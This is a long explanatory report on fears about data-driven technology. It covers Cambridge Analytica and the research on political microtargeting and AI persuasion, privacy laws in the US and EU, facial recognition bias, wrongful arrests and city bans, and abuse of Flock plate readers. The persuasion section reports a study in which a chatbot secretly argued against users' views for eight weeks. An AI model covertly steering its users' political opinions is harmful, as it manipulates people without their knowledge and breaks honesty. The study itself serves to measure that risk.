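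Simchon and colleagues reached a more worrying conclusion. They asked British participants to rate how persuasive they found ten real political adverts from Facebook, then measured how open each participant was to new experiences. People gave slightly higher ratings to adverts that suited their personality. They estimate that tailoring would persuade an extra 2,490 people in every 100,000, enough to decide a close election. But this figure counts people whose rating of an advert would rise past the middle of a five-point scale, and someone can find an advert persuasive without changing their vote.

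Turnout is easier to verify, because American states record who voted. Aggarwal and colleagues (2023) studied an $8.9 million online campaign against Trump in 2020, which targeted two million voters in five closely contested states over eight months. The campaign had no detectable effect on average turnout. It raised turnout by about 0.4 percentage points among people who leaned towards Joe Biden and lowered it by about 0.3 points among those who leaned towards Trump, though the decrease could easily be due to chance. *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout*, published in January 2026, argues that studies of average effects can miss effects on the groups that campaigns target.

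Effects this small could still matter in a close election. In 2016 Trump won Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin by less than one percentage point each, so nobody can prove that Cambridge Analytica made no difference. The same is true of every television advert, rally and news story in those states. There is evidence that targeting sometimes gives a campaign a modest advantage, but not that a personality profile lets a company control how people vote.

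### Does AI make the old fear more accurate?

Cambridge Analytica needed people to write its adverts, which limited how many versions it could produce. A language model can write a different message for every voter at almost no cost. It can also guess some personal traits from what people write, without giving them a quiz.

Tailoring messages to the reader has done little to make AI-written messages more persuasive. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, had GPT-4 write political messages with and without information about the reader. The tailored messages moved opinion by 4.83 percentage points and the generic ones by 6.20, a difference that could be due to chance. Argyle and colleagues (2025) also found that AI messages changed attitudes, but that neither tailoring nor conversation was much more persuasive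 than a single generic message. In three experiments from 2025 with almost 77,000 people in Britain, Kobi Hackenburg and others found that personal information improved an AI's persuasiveness by less than one percentage point.

The main result on the other side comes from Francesco Salvi and colleagues (2025), who compared GPT-4 that had personal data with human debaters who had none. In short online debates, GPT-4's odds of persuasion were 81.2% higher, a figure that combines the effect of the data with the effect of replacing a person with an AI. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) misleadingly attributes the increase to personalization alone and calls this a consensus in the literature, which is also misleading. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes the comparison correctly and notes that other large studies found little benefit from tailoring.

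In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), people changed their minds slightly more in conversations where the AI tailored its messages. The link between opinion change and explicit calls to action was more than four times as strong. Neither result proves cause and effect, since an AI may urge action mainly when the other person already seems to agree.

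Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) ran the most realistic test so far, reported in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 American voters to use it for everyday tasks. Participants who already used another AI were asked to bring a summary of what it knew about them, and everyone had four weeks to get used to the new chatbot. For the next eight weeks, it secretly argued against some participants' views on a universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Others used an unmodified chatbot, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

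The secret campaign shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or about one percentage point on a yes-or-no question. The single open conversation shifted them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. The secret campaign had less effect largely because the subject seldom came up. After five weeks, only a third of the targeted participants had seen any mention of a basic income, and 40% never did, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to give it more chances to come up.

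The experiment covered one policy, and the researchers paid people to keep using the chatbot. They also measured the effect of the open conversation right after it, when the effect was probably strongest. A one-point shift might still matter to a company with hundreds of millions of users. But participants had used the chatbot for three months and it had access to their personal background, which is close to what people feared from Cambridge Analytica, and it barely changed their views.

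The 2018 fear therefore describes today's software more accurately than it described the software of the time, but its central claim, that secret profiles let a campaign steer voters who are not paying attention, still looks inflated. AI can be very persuasive when people agree to discuss politics with it, and the persuasion seems to come mainly from the arguments rather than from knowledge of the person's psychology. That is a reason to worry about who controls popular chatbots.

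### The $5 billion penalty

In July 2019 the FTC announced that Facebook would pay a $5 billion penalty, about 9% of its 2018 revenue and by far the largest anyone had imposed over privacy. The agency accused Facebook of breaking a 2012 order by misleading users about their privacy settings. Even if users chose the strictest sharing settings, Facebook could pass their information to apps their friends used, unless they found and used a separate opt-out page.

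The penalty was for the misuse of data and had nothing to do with voters. Under the new 20-year order, Facebook must cut off app developers who cannot justify their need for data, and its chief executive must personally certify every quarter that the company is complying. These rules address what Kogan's app did. Facebook had already announced in 2014 that it would end apps' access to friends' data, but the FTC alleges that some apps kept that access until at least June 2018.

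Cambridge Analytica was only part of the reason for the size of the FTC's fine. The case also covered face recognition settings and Facebook's use of phone numbers for advertising when users had provided them for security. The 2012 order allowed the FTC to fine Facebook, which it usually cannot do for a company's first deception. Britain had no such order and fined Facebook £500,000, the most its law then allowed. Two of the five FTC commissioners voted against the settlement. One of them, Rohit Chopra, objected that it left Facebook's advertising business and its incentives to collect data unchanged.

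### How California got its privacy law

California's privacy law began with Alastair Mactaggart, a San Francisco property developer. In early 2017, a year before the scandal, he hired a small staff to draft a ballot measure (Confessore, 2018). The measure would have required businesses to put a "Do Not Sell My Personal Information" button on their websites, according to KQED's *Facebook, Even as It Apologizes for Scandal, Funds Campaign*.

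The scandal weakened the opposition. Facebook had given $200,000 to the campaign against the measure in February 2018. It stopped contributing in April, the week its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, apologized to Congress, according to WHYY's *Facebook will stop opposing a user privacy initiative in California*. Mactaggart's campaign collected about 625,000 signatures, almost twice as many as it needed.

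The campaign then offered to withdraw the measure if legislators passed a similar law. The California Secretary of State (2018) had set June 28 as the last day for withdrawal, and the bill passed that day by 36–0 and 69–0 (IVN, *California Legislature Passes Most Sweeping Privacy Protection in Country*, 2018). Technology companies were reportedly prepared to spend $100 million to defeat the ballot measure. A law that the legislature could later amend threatened them less than one approved by voters.

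The scandal helped the law pass, but the ballot measure and its deadline probably mattered more. The law's content also predates the public alarm. Its opening findings, in the California Legislature's *Bill Text* (2018), mention Cambridge Analytica for misusing personal data, not for swaying voters. The law lets people find out what personal data a business holds about them, have it deleted and stop its sale.

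Those rights address the documented misuse fairly well, including the trade in consumer data that supplied most of Cambridge Analytica's files. But the law covers businesses and not political campaigns, and it requires people to opt out themselves. IAPP's *California passes landmark privacy legislation* quotes Nicole Ozer of the ACLU, who called the law hastily drafted and said it "utterly fails" to provide the protection people wanted. One of her complaints was that Californians could not properly enforce their rights. In 2020, voters passed another measure backed by Mactaggart, which strengthened the law and created a dedicated privacy agency.

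### Europe's rules on political adverts

The European Union's regulation on political advertising addresses the supposed power of targeted adverts over voters. It aims to protect elections from targeted manipulation, according to Freshfields' *Political Advertising Regulation (PAR)*, and has applied in full since October 10, 2025. The European Commission's *Transparency and targeting of political advertising* also cites the growth of cross-border online adverts, so Cambridge Analytica was not the regulation's only cause.

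The law firm Osborne Clarke (2025) explains that the regulation defines political advertising broadly and requires political adverts to carry a label and a notice with further details. An online advertiser may use personal data to target people only if those people provided the data themselves and explicitly agreed to its use for political adverts. The regulation forbids profiling based on sensitive data, such as political opinions or ethnic origin.

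Kogan's app would have broken the consent rule, because its users' friends had not agreed to anything. The ban on profiling by political opinion also fits the evidence quite well, since in Tappin's experiment one simple characteristic, such as party, was enough to get the full advantage of targeting. The labels look weaker. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* reports experiments in which tailored adverts kept their advantage even when a pop-up told people that an advert might have been chosen for their personality.

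Rather than comply, Google announced in November 2024 that it would stop carrying political adverts in the EU before the rules applied. Meta, Facebook's parent company, followed in July 2025 and included adverts on social issues. Both complained of legal uncertainty and impractical requirements. Their withdrawal removed paid political targeting from the largest platforms more thoroughly than the regulation required. It also took away a cheap way for new parties and charities to reach people, including through untargeted adverts. Unpaid political posts remain, and the platforms still use personal data to decide who sees them.

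### Overdue law or the wrong target?

The exaggeration arguably did some good by making people care about a dull subject. Newspapers had reported on Cambridge Analytica's use of Facebook data in December 2015. Facebook demanded that the company delete the data, and no legislature acted. The 2018 coverage featured a whistleblower and offered an explanation for Trump's victory, and Congress questioned Zuckerberg within weeks. Denham (2020), in *Elizabeth Denham on the conclusion of the ICO's investigation*, recalls that the use of personal data became "a dinner table topic". The comparison is imperfect because Trump's election had made people more interested in everything about his campaign. Two of the most important privacy measures also began before the 2018 coverage, since the EU adopted the GDPR in 2016 and Mactaggart started work in 2017.

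The opposing argument is that the story of mind control drew attention to adverts and Facebook, when the larger problem was the trade in personal data. The ICO's inventory supports this. Without Kogan's app, Cambridge Analytica would still have held hundreds of facts about each of 160 million Americans, bought from companies that the $5 billion penalty did not apply to. The European rules show the drawback of regulating persuasion, since they led two companies to drop lawful political speech and were meant to prevent an effect that most experiments find to be modest.

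This criticism applies much less to California. Its law restricts the sale of data because its drafters had chosen to address that problem before the scandal. The alarm helped to pass the law, which did not depend on the exaggerated claim. Congress had no such bill close to passage and still has not enacted a general privacy law. In much of the United States, a consultancy could legally buy most of the same kinds of data today.

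## Facial recognition and the American city bans

In May 2019 San Francisco became the first American city to ban its police and other departments from using facial recognition. More than 20 local governments have since banned police use. Many campaigners for the bans argued that facial recognition worked badly, especially on darker-skinned women, whereas critics of Cambridge Analytica had feared that its technology worked too well. Other campaigners worried more about how police would use facial recognition once it worked.

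### One face, a database or a crowd

Facial recognition software gives each pair of faces a similarity score and reports a match if the score is above a threshold the operator chose. A stricter threshold produces fewer false matches but misses more genuine ones. How much an error matters depends on which of three jobs the software is doing.

Verification checks a claimed identity by comparing two images, as when a phone unlocks or a border gate compares a traveller with a passport photo. The person usually cooperates by looking at the camera and can try again after a failure.

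Police investigating a crime can compare a picture of an unknown person, often from a security camera, with a database of mugshots or driver's license photos to find similar faces. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, a study for the US standards agency NIST, explain that investigators can set the similarity threshold to zero, so that every search returns a fixed number of candidates, such as 50. If the culprit is not in the database, all 50 are innocent, and avoiding a false match depends on the person who reviews the list.

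Live scanning checks everyone who passes a camera against a watchlist and immediately alerts officers to possible matches. The officers have very little time to judge an alert before the person walks away.

Live scanning also has a base-rate problem. Almost everyone in the crowd is innocent, so even a small error rate can produce more false alerts than correct ones. Suppose cameras at a station scan 50,000 faces a day and the software wrongly flags one innocent person in 1,000, or about 50 people a day. If ten people on the watchlist also pass through and the software spots nine of them, officers receive about 59 alerts, of which about 15% are correct.

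The table shows the share of alerts that would be correct if the software spotted 90% of the wanted people among 50,000 passers-by:

| False alert rate | 1 wanted person passes | 10 pass | 100 pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2% | 15% | 64% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 15% | 64% | 95% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 64% | 95% | 99% |

Police systems can have a much lower false alert rate than the one in the example. London's Metropolitan Police reported ten false alerts from more than three million faces in the year to September 2025, or about one in 300,000. At that rate, the station would have one false alert roughly every six days. Fewer false alerts reduce wrongful stops but also make it more practical to scan everybody.

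### Too inaccurate or too powerful?

Campaigners for San Francisco's ban objected both to facial recognition's errors and to the surveillance it makes possible. EFF pointed to disproportionately high error rates. A coalition statement from the ACLU of Northern California called face surveillance "incompatible with a healthy democracy", an objection that applies however accurate the software is. The San Francisco Board of Supervisors found in the ordinance that the technology would worsen racial injustice and threaten people's ability to live free of continuous government monitoring.

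People can consistently fear both tracking and mistakes, because software can track most people well and still misidentify some of them. The libertarian magazine Reason (2021) wrote that "a sloppy panopticon is almost as dangerous as an effective one". But the two fears call for different safeguards. Someone who fears mistakes might accept police use once the software is accurate and officers check its results, while someone who fears tracking has more to worry about as the software improves.

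### The early evidence of bias

The best-known evidence of error came from *Gender Shades* (2018), in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial software that guesses whether a face is male or female. According to *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* (2023), one product misclassified 0.8% of lighter-skinned men and 34.7% of darker-skinned women. Facial recognition is a different task, which compares two faces and doesn't require guessing gender. Most media coverage missed this distinction, and Grother and colleagues complained that people had widely cited such results as evidence that facial recognition is inaccurate. The popular claim that facial recognition misidentifies a third of darker-skinned women was therefore unsupported, but the result was a good reason to test recognition software for similar problems.

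In 2018, the ACLU tested Amazon's facial recognition software, Rekognition, by comparing photos of all 535 members of Congress with 25,000 arrest photos. The software wrongly matched 28 members. About 40% of those 28 were people of color, who made up 20% of Congress. *What Science Really Says About Facial Recognition Accuracy and Bias Concerns* (2021, updated July 2026), an article by the Security Industry Association, a trade group, calls the test intentionally skewed. The ACLU had used Rekognition's default threshold of 80%, while Amazon recommended 99% for police. Amazon later ran a similar test at 99% with 850,000 images and reported no false matches.

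The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, a 2026 report, adds that if people of color were over-represented in the arrest photos, they would also receive more of the false matches. The ACLU replied that a product with an unsuitable default and little guidance was dangerous. The ACLU's test was fairly good evidence of the results a careless police department might get, though it was weak evidence of bias in the algorithm.

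NIST's 2019 study was much stronger. Grother and colleagues ran 189 algorithms on 18.27 million photos of 8.49 million people. False match rates often differed between demographic groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while missed match rates usually differed by a factor of less than three. In photos from immigration applications, false matches were most common among West African, East African and East Asian people and least common among Eastern Europeans. Several algorithms from China did well on East Asian faces, which suggests that the choice of training photos matters. False matches were also more common among women than men, and among children and the elderly than middle-aged adults.

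Some highly accurate search algorithms showed no detectable difference in false matches between demographic groups, a finding that the Security Industry Association says critics ignored. The association also blames much of the reported gap on visa fraud in the Somali data, since one person who applied under two names would look like a false match. Such fraud may have inflated some of the international comparisons, but it cannot explain the elevated false match rates for Native American, Black and Asian people in American mugshots.

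### Current results depend on which error one counts

Facial recognition has improved greatly since 2019. According to the Security Industry Association, NIST's report of June 15, 2026 shows that the leading algorithm recognized 99.94% of pairs of visa photos showing the same person, when set to falsely match one in a million pairs showing different people. In mugshots, each of the top 100 algorithms recognized more than 99.5% of same-person pairs among Black men, Black women, white men and white women. For 99 of these algorithms, the score was lowest for white men.

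Those percentages measure how often the software recognizes the right person, not how often it picks the wrong one. False matches are the error that leads to false arrests, and they are still much more common for some groups than for others. The Federation of American Scientists calculates from NIST's data that, among the ten best algorithms, the false match rate is on average 23 times higher for West Africans than for Eastern Europeans, and 4.6 times higher for women than for men. The top algorithm of March 2025 falsely matched West African women over 65 in about 1 in 50 comparisons, which is 358 times its rate for Eastern European men aged 35 to 50.

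These comparisons are deliberately hard because each one pairs two people of the same sex, age group and region of birth, according to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*. The Federation also warns that ratios between small groups are unreliable and that country of birth is an imperfect substitute for race. The chief scientist of a facial recognition company told the Federation's researchers that the difference between racial groups in practice is about 1.5-fold, though a vendor has an obvious interest in a low figure. Some companies have narrowed the gap since 2018, while others have let it grow.

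In *The Flawed Claims About Bias in Facial Recognition* (2022), the lawyer Stewart Baker argued that a couple of technical issues explain most of the disparities. That is plausible for missed matches, which often result from badly lit photos. But NIST points out that false matches happen even between excellent photos and can occur when the training data contain too few faces from a group.

None of these tests used the kind of image that police often have. The Federation reports that the algorithm that was best at matching mugshots missed about one genuine match in 500 on that task, but about one in 30 when it compared photos from a kiosk with visa photos. Surveillance footage is even harder to match, and researchers have no large collection of it in which they know who everyone is, so nobody can say how often police searches return the wrong person.

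### At least 16 wrongful arrests

The ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest Due to False Facial Recognition* (June 10, 2026) reported that 15 Americans were known to have been wrongfully arrested after a false match. The ACLU had known of seven in 2024. Its list of states where this has happened omits Kentucky, where police arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio in 2024, so the total is at least 16. The Federation's March 2026 figure of nine looks too low.

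| Person and place of arrest | How it happened |
|---|---|
| Nijeer Parks, New Jersey, 2019 | Police did not wait for DNA and fingerprint results that would have pointed to someone else |
| Michael Oliver, Detroit, 2019 | A witness chose his photo from a lineup, although he had tattooed arms and the suspect did not |
| Robert Williams, Detroit, 2020 | Police relied on a poor shop video and a photo lineup, and never asked about his alibi |
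| Kimberlee Williams, Oklahoma, 2021 | Maryland detectives compared two photos themselves and did not check whether she had been in Maryland |
| Christopher Gatlin, St. Louis, 2021 | Police searched with a grainy image of a hooded, partly hidden face |
| Alonzo Sawyer, Maryland, 2022 | A probation officer who had met him supported the match |
| Randal Quran Reid, Georgia, 2022 | Louisiana police obtained a warrant, although he had never been to the state |
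| Porcha Woodruff, Detroit, 2023 | A victim chose her photo, but she was eight months pregnant and the suspect was not |
| Jason Killinger, Reno, 2023 | A casino's system mistook him for a banned customer, and an officer believed it over his identity documents |
| Alain Vizcay Osorio, Kentucky, 2024 | A detective allegedly relied on the match alone in a check fraud case |
| Robert Dillon, Florida, 2024 | A restaurant employee chose his photo, although he lived more than 300 miles away |
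| Trevis Williams, New York, 2025 | Police arrested him although he was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the suspect |
| Angela Lipps, Tennessee, 2025 | Police in North Dakota allegedly sought no other evidence before obtaining a warrant |

The other three are Javier Lorenzano-Nunez in Phoenix, Beau Burgess in Orlando and a North Carolina man arrested by the sheriff's office in Jacksonville, Florida. The North Carolina man spent three months in jail and lost his job, his home and custody of his children before prosecutors dropped the charges.

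The software is supposed to find people who look alike, so even a false match tends to resemble the suspect. Yu and Wessler, in *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance*, explain how this can mislead a witness. Police put the lookalike's photo beside photos of people who resemble the suspect less, and the witness naturally chooses the lookalike. That choice seems to confirm the match independently, but it mostly reflects the resemblance the software already found. Tainted lineups contributed to at least seven of the wrongful arrests.

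It is unclear who ran the facial recognition search that led to Kimberlee Williams's arrest. A bank investigator sent a fraud suspect's picture to a national email list of police and private investigators, and somebody on the list replied with Williams's name. Detectives thought she looked like the suspect and obtained warrants without telling the court about the software. Williams spent six months in jail.

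Officers often treat a facial recognition match as enough evidence for an arrest when it is only a lead. McConvey (2026) concludes this about Jacksonville police in *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*. *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman who spent six months* (McConvey, 2026) reports that Lipps makes the same allegation against police in Fargo. *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (ID Tech, 2026) reports that a Kentucky department was already supposed to treat matches only as leads under its own policy.

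Sixteen is small compared with the 2,878 arrests that New York police alone made with the help of facial recognition in its first five years of use. But it is a minimum, because some suspects never learn that police used the software, and an innocent person who pleads guilty is unlikely to be counted.

Most of the known victims are Black, which fits the evidence of higher false match rates but does not prove that biased software caused the arrests. Who gets arrested also depends on whom police choose to search for. Biometric Update's *US cities weigh value of facial recognition for police* describes 15 requests for searches in New Orleans between October 2022 and July 2023, all of which were attempts to identify Black people.

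### How the bans spread

San Francisco's ban on facial recognition grew out of an error by a license plate reader. In 2014 the reader misidentified Denise Green's car as stolen, and six officers forced her to her knees at gunpoint. The city paid $500,000 to settle her lawsuits and began to review its surveillance policies, according to the Los Angeles Times' *San Francisco bans city use of facial recognition technology tools* (2019). The resulting ordinance banned city departments from using facial recognition and required the Board of Supervisors' approval for other surveillance tools. It did not apply to private companies.

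The wording of San Francisco's ban covered the iPhones that many city employees had, because they unlocked by scanning the owner's face. Few people had wanted to stop this form of verification. Later in 2019, the Board of Supervisors amended the city's Administrative Code to let departments acquire and keep devices with facial recognition under certain conditions.

About 18 cities had banned police use of facial recognition by the end of 2020, and five more followed in 2021, Biometric Update reports. Many of the bans came after a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd in May 2020. Worry about the software was already widespread, but protests across the country after the murder put pressure on councils to restrain the police, which helps explain why so many acted that year. No city passed a ban in 2022 or 2023.

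### Virginia and New Orleans change course

Metz's *First, they banned facial recognition. Now they're not so sure* describes how two of the bans were rolled back. Virginia's 2021 law barred local and campus police from using facial recognition unless the legislature authorized it, which it did the following March. The ban had also left a large gap, because the state police could still use the software and run searches for local departments.

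Virginia's new law requires annual reports and an algorithm with a true positive rate of at least 98% in NIST's tests. This threshold seems to respond directly to the fear of error, but a product can meet it while producing many more false matches for one group than another. The law also requires "minimal" variation between groups but sets no numerical limit. According to its sponsor, Scott Surovell, police must independently corroborate a match before an arrest, a requirement more relevant to the known cases.

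The New Orleans council banned facial recognition in late 2020 with no votes against. In July 2022 it voted four to two to let police request searches in investigations of violent crime. Dave (2022) reports in *U.S. cities are backing off banning facial recognition as crime rises* that homicides had risen 67% in two years compared with the previous two. The police superintendent told reporters that the technology was needed to solve these crimes. Dave also points to increased lobbying by developers. Adam Schwartz of EFF told Metz that American politics swings between fear of government surveillance and fear of crime.

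In the first nine months after New Orleans eased its ban on facial recognition, police ran 13 searches, which produced five possible identities and no arrests. Investigators judged two of the five to be bad matches. Thirteen searches are too few to show whether the software is useful, but they suggest that the ban had not been a major obstacle to solving murders.

Compliance was poor before and after the repeal. EPIC (2022), a privacy group, reports that New Orleans adopted its ban after police admitted they had hidden their use of facial recognition from the council for years. In May 2025, the Washington Post revealed that the city's police had been receiving live alerts from the private camera network of Project NOLA, a nonprofit run by a former officer. The network had more than 200 cameras with facial recognition at businesses and homes, and its software notified officers when a passer-by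 matched a watchlist.

Agaro (2025), in *Project Dystopia*, an analysis for EPIC, argues that this clearly violated the 2022 ordinance, which allowed searches only in specific cases of violent crime. In response, the council considered an ordinance to permit live scanning. Continuous monitoring, a fear that had sounded speculative in 2019, had become real in one American city. The system had operated through a private body, in breach of rules that the council had already loosened.

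Officers in San Francisco and Austin got around the bans by asking colleagues in neighbouring jurisdictions to run searches for them. A city ban can therefore fail while still in force, unless it also forbids departments to use results that others obtain.

### Limiting what police may do with a match

Detroit took a narrower approach in June 2024, when it settled Robert Williams's lawsuit. Police may still run facial recognition searches, but they may not arrest someone on a match alone. Yu and Wessler explain that police also may not seek an arrest warrant based only on a match and a photo lineup. They need independent evidence linking a matched person to the crime before they put that person in a lineup. The settlement also requires training and an audit of earlier cases, and a federal court can enforce it for four years.

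These rules closely fit the documented harm. If they had been in force earlier, they would probably have prevented all three of Detroit's known wrongful arrests. They would also have addressed the lineup problem in Dillon's case. A more accurate algorithm might not have, because it can still return an innocent lookalike when the culprit is missing from the database. Indiana now has a similar protection in state law.

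The weakness of such rules is that they rely on detectives to be candid with judges. According to the ACLU, police did not tell the court that Dillon lived five hours away or that a plate reader search had found no trace of his car near the restaurant. Human review of the match is not enough either. The Federation notes that the software is often better than people at comparing faces and tends to err in difficult cases, which reviewers are least able to correct.

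Courts may now extend part of Detroit's rule elsewhere. On November 6, 2026, Judge S. Chad Meredith allowed Osorio's lawsuit against the Kentucky detective to proceed. He wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". For now, he also denied the detective qualified immunity, which protects officials from lawsuits unless they violated clearly established rights. He did not decide whether the detective did what Osorio alleges.

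Legislators are considering similar limits. According to ID Tech, a New Jersey committee has advanced a bill to restrict the use of face matches in arrest warrants. Another New Jersey bill would only order the attorney general to study how police use facial recognition software and how accurate it is, then recommend a statewide policy (Janoski, 2026, *NJ lawmakers want safeguards for police use of AI, facial recognition software*). In New York, attempts to ban police use were already meeting resistance in 2022.

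Members of Congress revived a broader proposal in September 2026. Under the bill, federal agencies would need explicit authorization from Congress to use biometric systems, which identify people by their faces or other physical features (Kimery, 2026, *US lawmakers revive broader federal biometric surveillance moratorium*). Currently, an agency usually adopts a system before legislators find out about it.

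### Live scanning in Europe and Britain

The European Union regulates live scanning separately from other facial recognition. Since February 2025 the AI Act has prohibited police from using it in public places except to search for missing people and victims of crimes such as kidnapping, to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life, or to look for suspects in listed serious crimes. A country must first pass its own law to allow these uses, and a court or independent authority must approve each use. In an emergency, police can start scanning and request approval within 24 hours. The Act treats searches of recorded footage as high-risk but does not ban them.

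British police began trials of live facial recognition in 2015 without a law written for it. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had used it unlawfully, partly because officers had too much freedom to decide whom to put on a watchlist and where to place the cameras. The force revised its policies and continued using the technology.

In November 2026 the UK policing minister, Sarah Jones, promised a law that would set "parameters and principles" for live facial recognition, after a public consultation. TechRadar's *UK policing minister promises new facial recognition camera laws after criticism* quotes Jones saying police should not use the technology to find someone with an unpaid parking fine. That limit would address function creep, but Jones made the promise 11 years after the trials began, when police were already using the cameras routinely.

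### The technopanic charge

When San Francisco passed its ban, Adam Thierer suggested that the country was in a facial recognition technopanic. ITIF's *Facial-Recognition Technology* (2019) accused the ACLU and EFF of describing a false dystopia in which cameras on every corner identify people, the software is biased and police imprison innocent people because of false matches.

That picture was partly exaggerated, since most American cities did not scan faces live in 2019 and most still don't. But NIST confirmed the bias in many algorithms less than a month after ITIF's article appeared, and by then police had already arrested Parks and Oliver, though the public did not yet know about the arrests.

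Reason's *Are We Seeing Early Signs of a Facial Recognition Technopanic?* replied at the time to Thierer, who expected society to learn to govern facial recognition as it had learned to govern earlier tools. The article answered that the NSA's secret surveillance was not an encouraging precedent. Thierer objected more to a complete ban than to the fears behind it. As the article also pointed out, he himself wanted to prohibit governments from tracking faces in real time, require a subpoena for privately held face records, and make police delete data after a set period.

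### What happens to the bans as accuracy improves?

If a council bans facial recognition because it makes mistakes, vendors can argue for lifting the ban once their products improve. The industry already makes this argument, and Virginia wrote an accuracy score into the law that replaced its ban. The racial argument may also lose some of its force as more white people, such as Dillon and Lipps, become victims of false matches. Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man* makes this point but adds that such cases could provoke more outrage.

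But better accuracy does not explain the retreats of 2022. Officials in New Orleans talked about murders rather than NIST scores, and the council members who wanted to keep the ban still cited racial error rates. In Kugler's experiment, warning people about errors did little to reduce their comfort with the technology, which also suggests that error rates were never the main basis of public support.

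Better software does not guarantee fewer wrongful arrests. If an algorithm makes half as many mistakes per search but police run ten times as many searches, they will make five times as many mistakes. Larger databases are also more likely to contain someone who closely resembles the suspect. There is therefore still a strong case for corroborating matches, even if greater accuracy weakens the argument that errors justify a ban.

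The objection to tracking does not depend on error rates. *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms* (Guariglia, 2025) presents EFF's position that police use is too dangerous whether or not the software is fully accurate. Europe's restrictions on live scanning are compatible with that view, since they would apply even to a system that never made a mistake. A rule like Detroit's would not help someone whom police had correctly identified at a protest.

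## Flock license plate readers and the cancelled contracts

San Francisco's ban on facial recognition grew out of a license plate reader's mistake, but plate readers kept spreading for years with little opposition. Then, in 2026, cities and counties began cancelling their contracts by the dozen. Most of the anger was at Flock Safety, an Atlanta company that installed its first camera in 2017. The fear of Flock rests on unusually good evidence, largely because the system logs every search officers make.

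### What a search can find

Flock's standard camera is about the size of a shoebox. It can run on solar power and send its pictures over a mobile phone network, so it works almost anywhere. Software reads each passing vehicle's plate and, according to Michigan Public (2026), also records the make, model and colour, which police can use as search terms. Flock calls these details a "vehicle fingerprint". An officer without a plate number can search, for example, for any white minivan with bumper stickers.

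Officers can look up where a vehicle has been, or put its plate on a "hot list" and get an alert the next time a camera reads it. They need a login but no warrant. Until August 2026, Flock deleted records after 30 days by default.

Each police department chooses whether to share its data. Departments that do can search one another's cameras across city and state lines, so an officer in a town with ten cameras may be able to follow a car across much of the country. Some housing associations and shopping centres also lease cameras and can let the police search them.

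A camera costs around $3,000 a year, which even small towns can afford. By its own count, Flock had more than 120,000 cameras by August 2026, making 20 billion plate scans a month. The security researcher Joshua Michael has since published a map showing more than 170,000. He says he took the locations from Flock's mapping system, using an access token that its website had exposed (Smalley, 2026, *Bipartisan backlash to ALPRs grows as two high-profile bills are introduced*).

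### Officers who tracked their partners

In August 2026 the Washington Post reported that authorities had charged or accused at least 50 officers over unauthorized use of plate readers. The investigation, also published in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *How rogue officers turned a nationwide camera network into a tool* (2026), found that 46 of the cases involved Flock. In 26 cases, investigators or prosecutors said officers had spied on wives, girlfriends, former partners, those partners' new partners or women they wanted to meet.

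According to search logs, Michael Steffman, a police chief in Georgia, looked up the plates of his former girlfriend Marci Bakely and her teenage daughter about 600 times. Bakely could not understand how he knew where she was. She bought a hidden-camera detector and asked mechanics three times to check her car for trackers. A judge refused her a restraining order because she could not prove that the abuse was continuing. State agents arrested Steffman in November 2025, and he died before his trial.

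Flock has 140,000 active users, so 46 cases amount to about one user in 3,000. David Ulevitch, a partner at one of Flock's investors, called the number "infinitesimally small". The count may be incomplete, because some cases came to light only by luck. Prosecutors say a Milwaukee officer searched for a woman he was dating and her former partner 179 times in two months. He gave "investigation" as the reason every time, according to IBTimes UK's *Police Surveillance Abuse Exposed as Officers Face Allegations*. His department learned of it after one of the victims looked up her own plate on a public website.

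Later counts are higher. The Institute for Justice, a nonprofit law firm, has a database of more than 100 cases of police using the technology for "romantic stalking", according to Common Dreams. A police officer fired for misuse in Niceville, Florida, told the Post that "pretty much everybody" there used the system improperly. His chief replied that an audit had found only one offender. Serious misuse is well documented, but nobody has shown that it is typical.

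The cameras can also lead police to the wrong driver. Lindsey Isaacs told a Senate hearing in September 2026 that she had spent 13 days in jail in Florida. Her car was the same model as one linked to a crime a few miles away. A vehicle fingerprint narrows a search to cars that look alike, so police should treat it only as a lead, as they should a face match.

### Searches from outside the city

The fear that outside agencies search local data is also accurate. In May 2025, 404 Media analysed search logs from Danville, Illinois, and found more than 4,000 searches that state and local police made for federal agencies or with a possible immigration purpose. TechSpot (2026) cites reports that a Texas sheriff's office searched for a woman who had had an abortion, and that federal agents used plate readers to identify people at a gun show. These two cases alarmed very different groups of voters.

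Some cities did not know who could search their cameras. California law forbids police to share plate data with federal or out-of-state agencies. In early 2026, police in Mountain View, California, discovered that Flock had switched on a "nationwide" setting without telling them. According to Berkeley PAB, the setting gave federal agencies, including the Air Force and the ATF, access to the city's data. A similar setting that allowed searches from elsewhere in California had been active on 29 of the city's 30 cameras.

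In a similar dispute, Flock told Santa Cruz that the violations had stopped and that it had disabled national searches for Californian agencies. It also said it now blocked searches containing words such as "ICE" or "immigration", Fortune (2026) reports. Santa Cruz cancelled its contract anyway. The word filter catches only officers who state their real purpose, so it would not have caught the Milwaukee officer's 179 "investigations".

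### Constant tracking, data sales and face recognition

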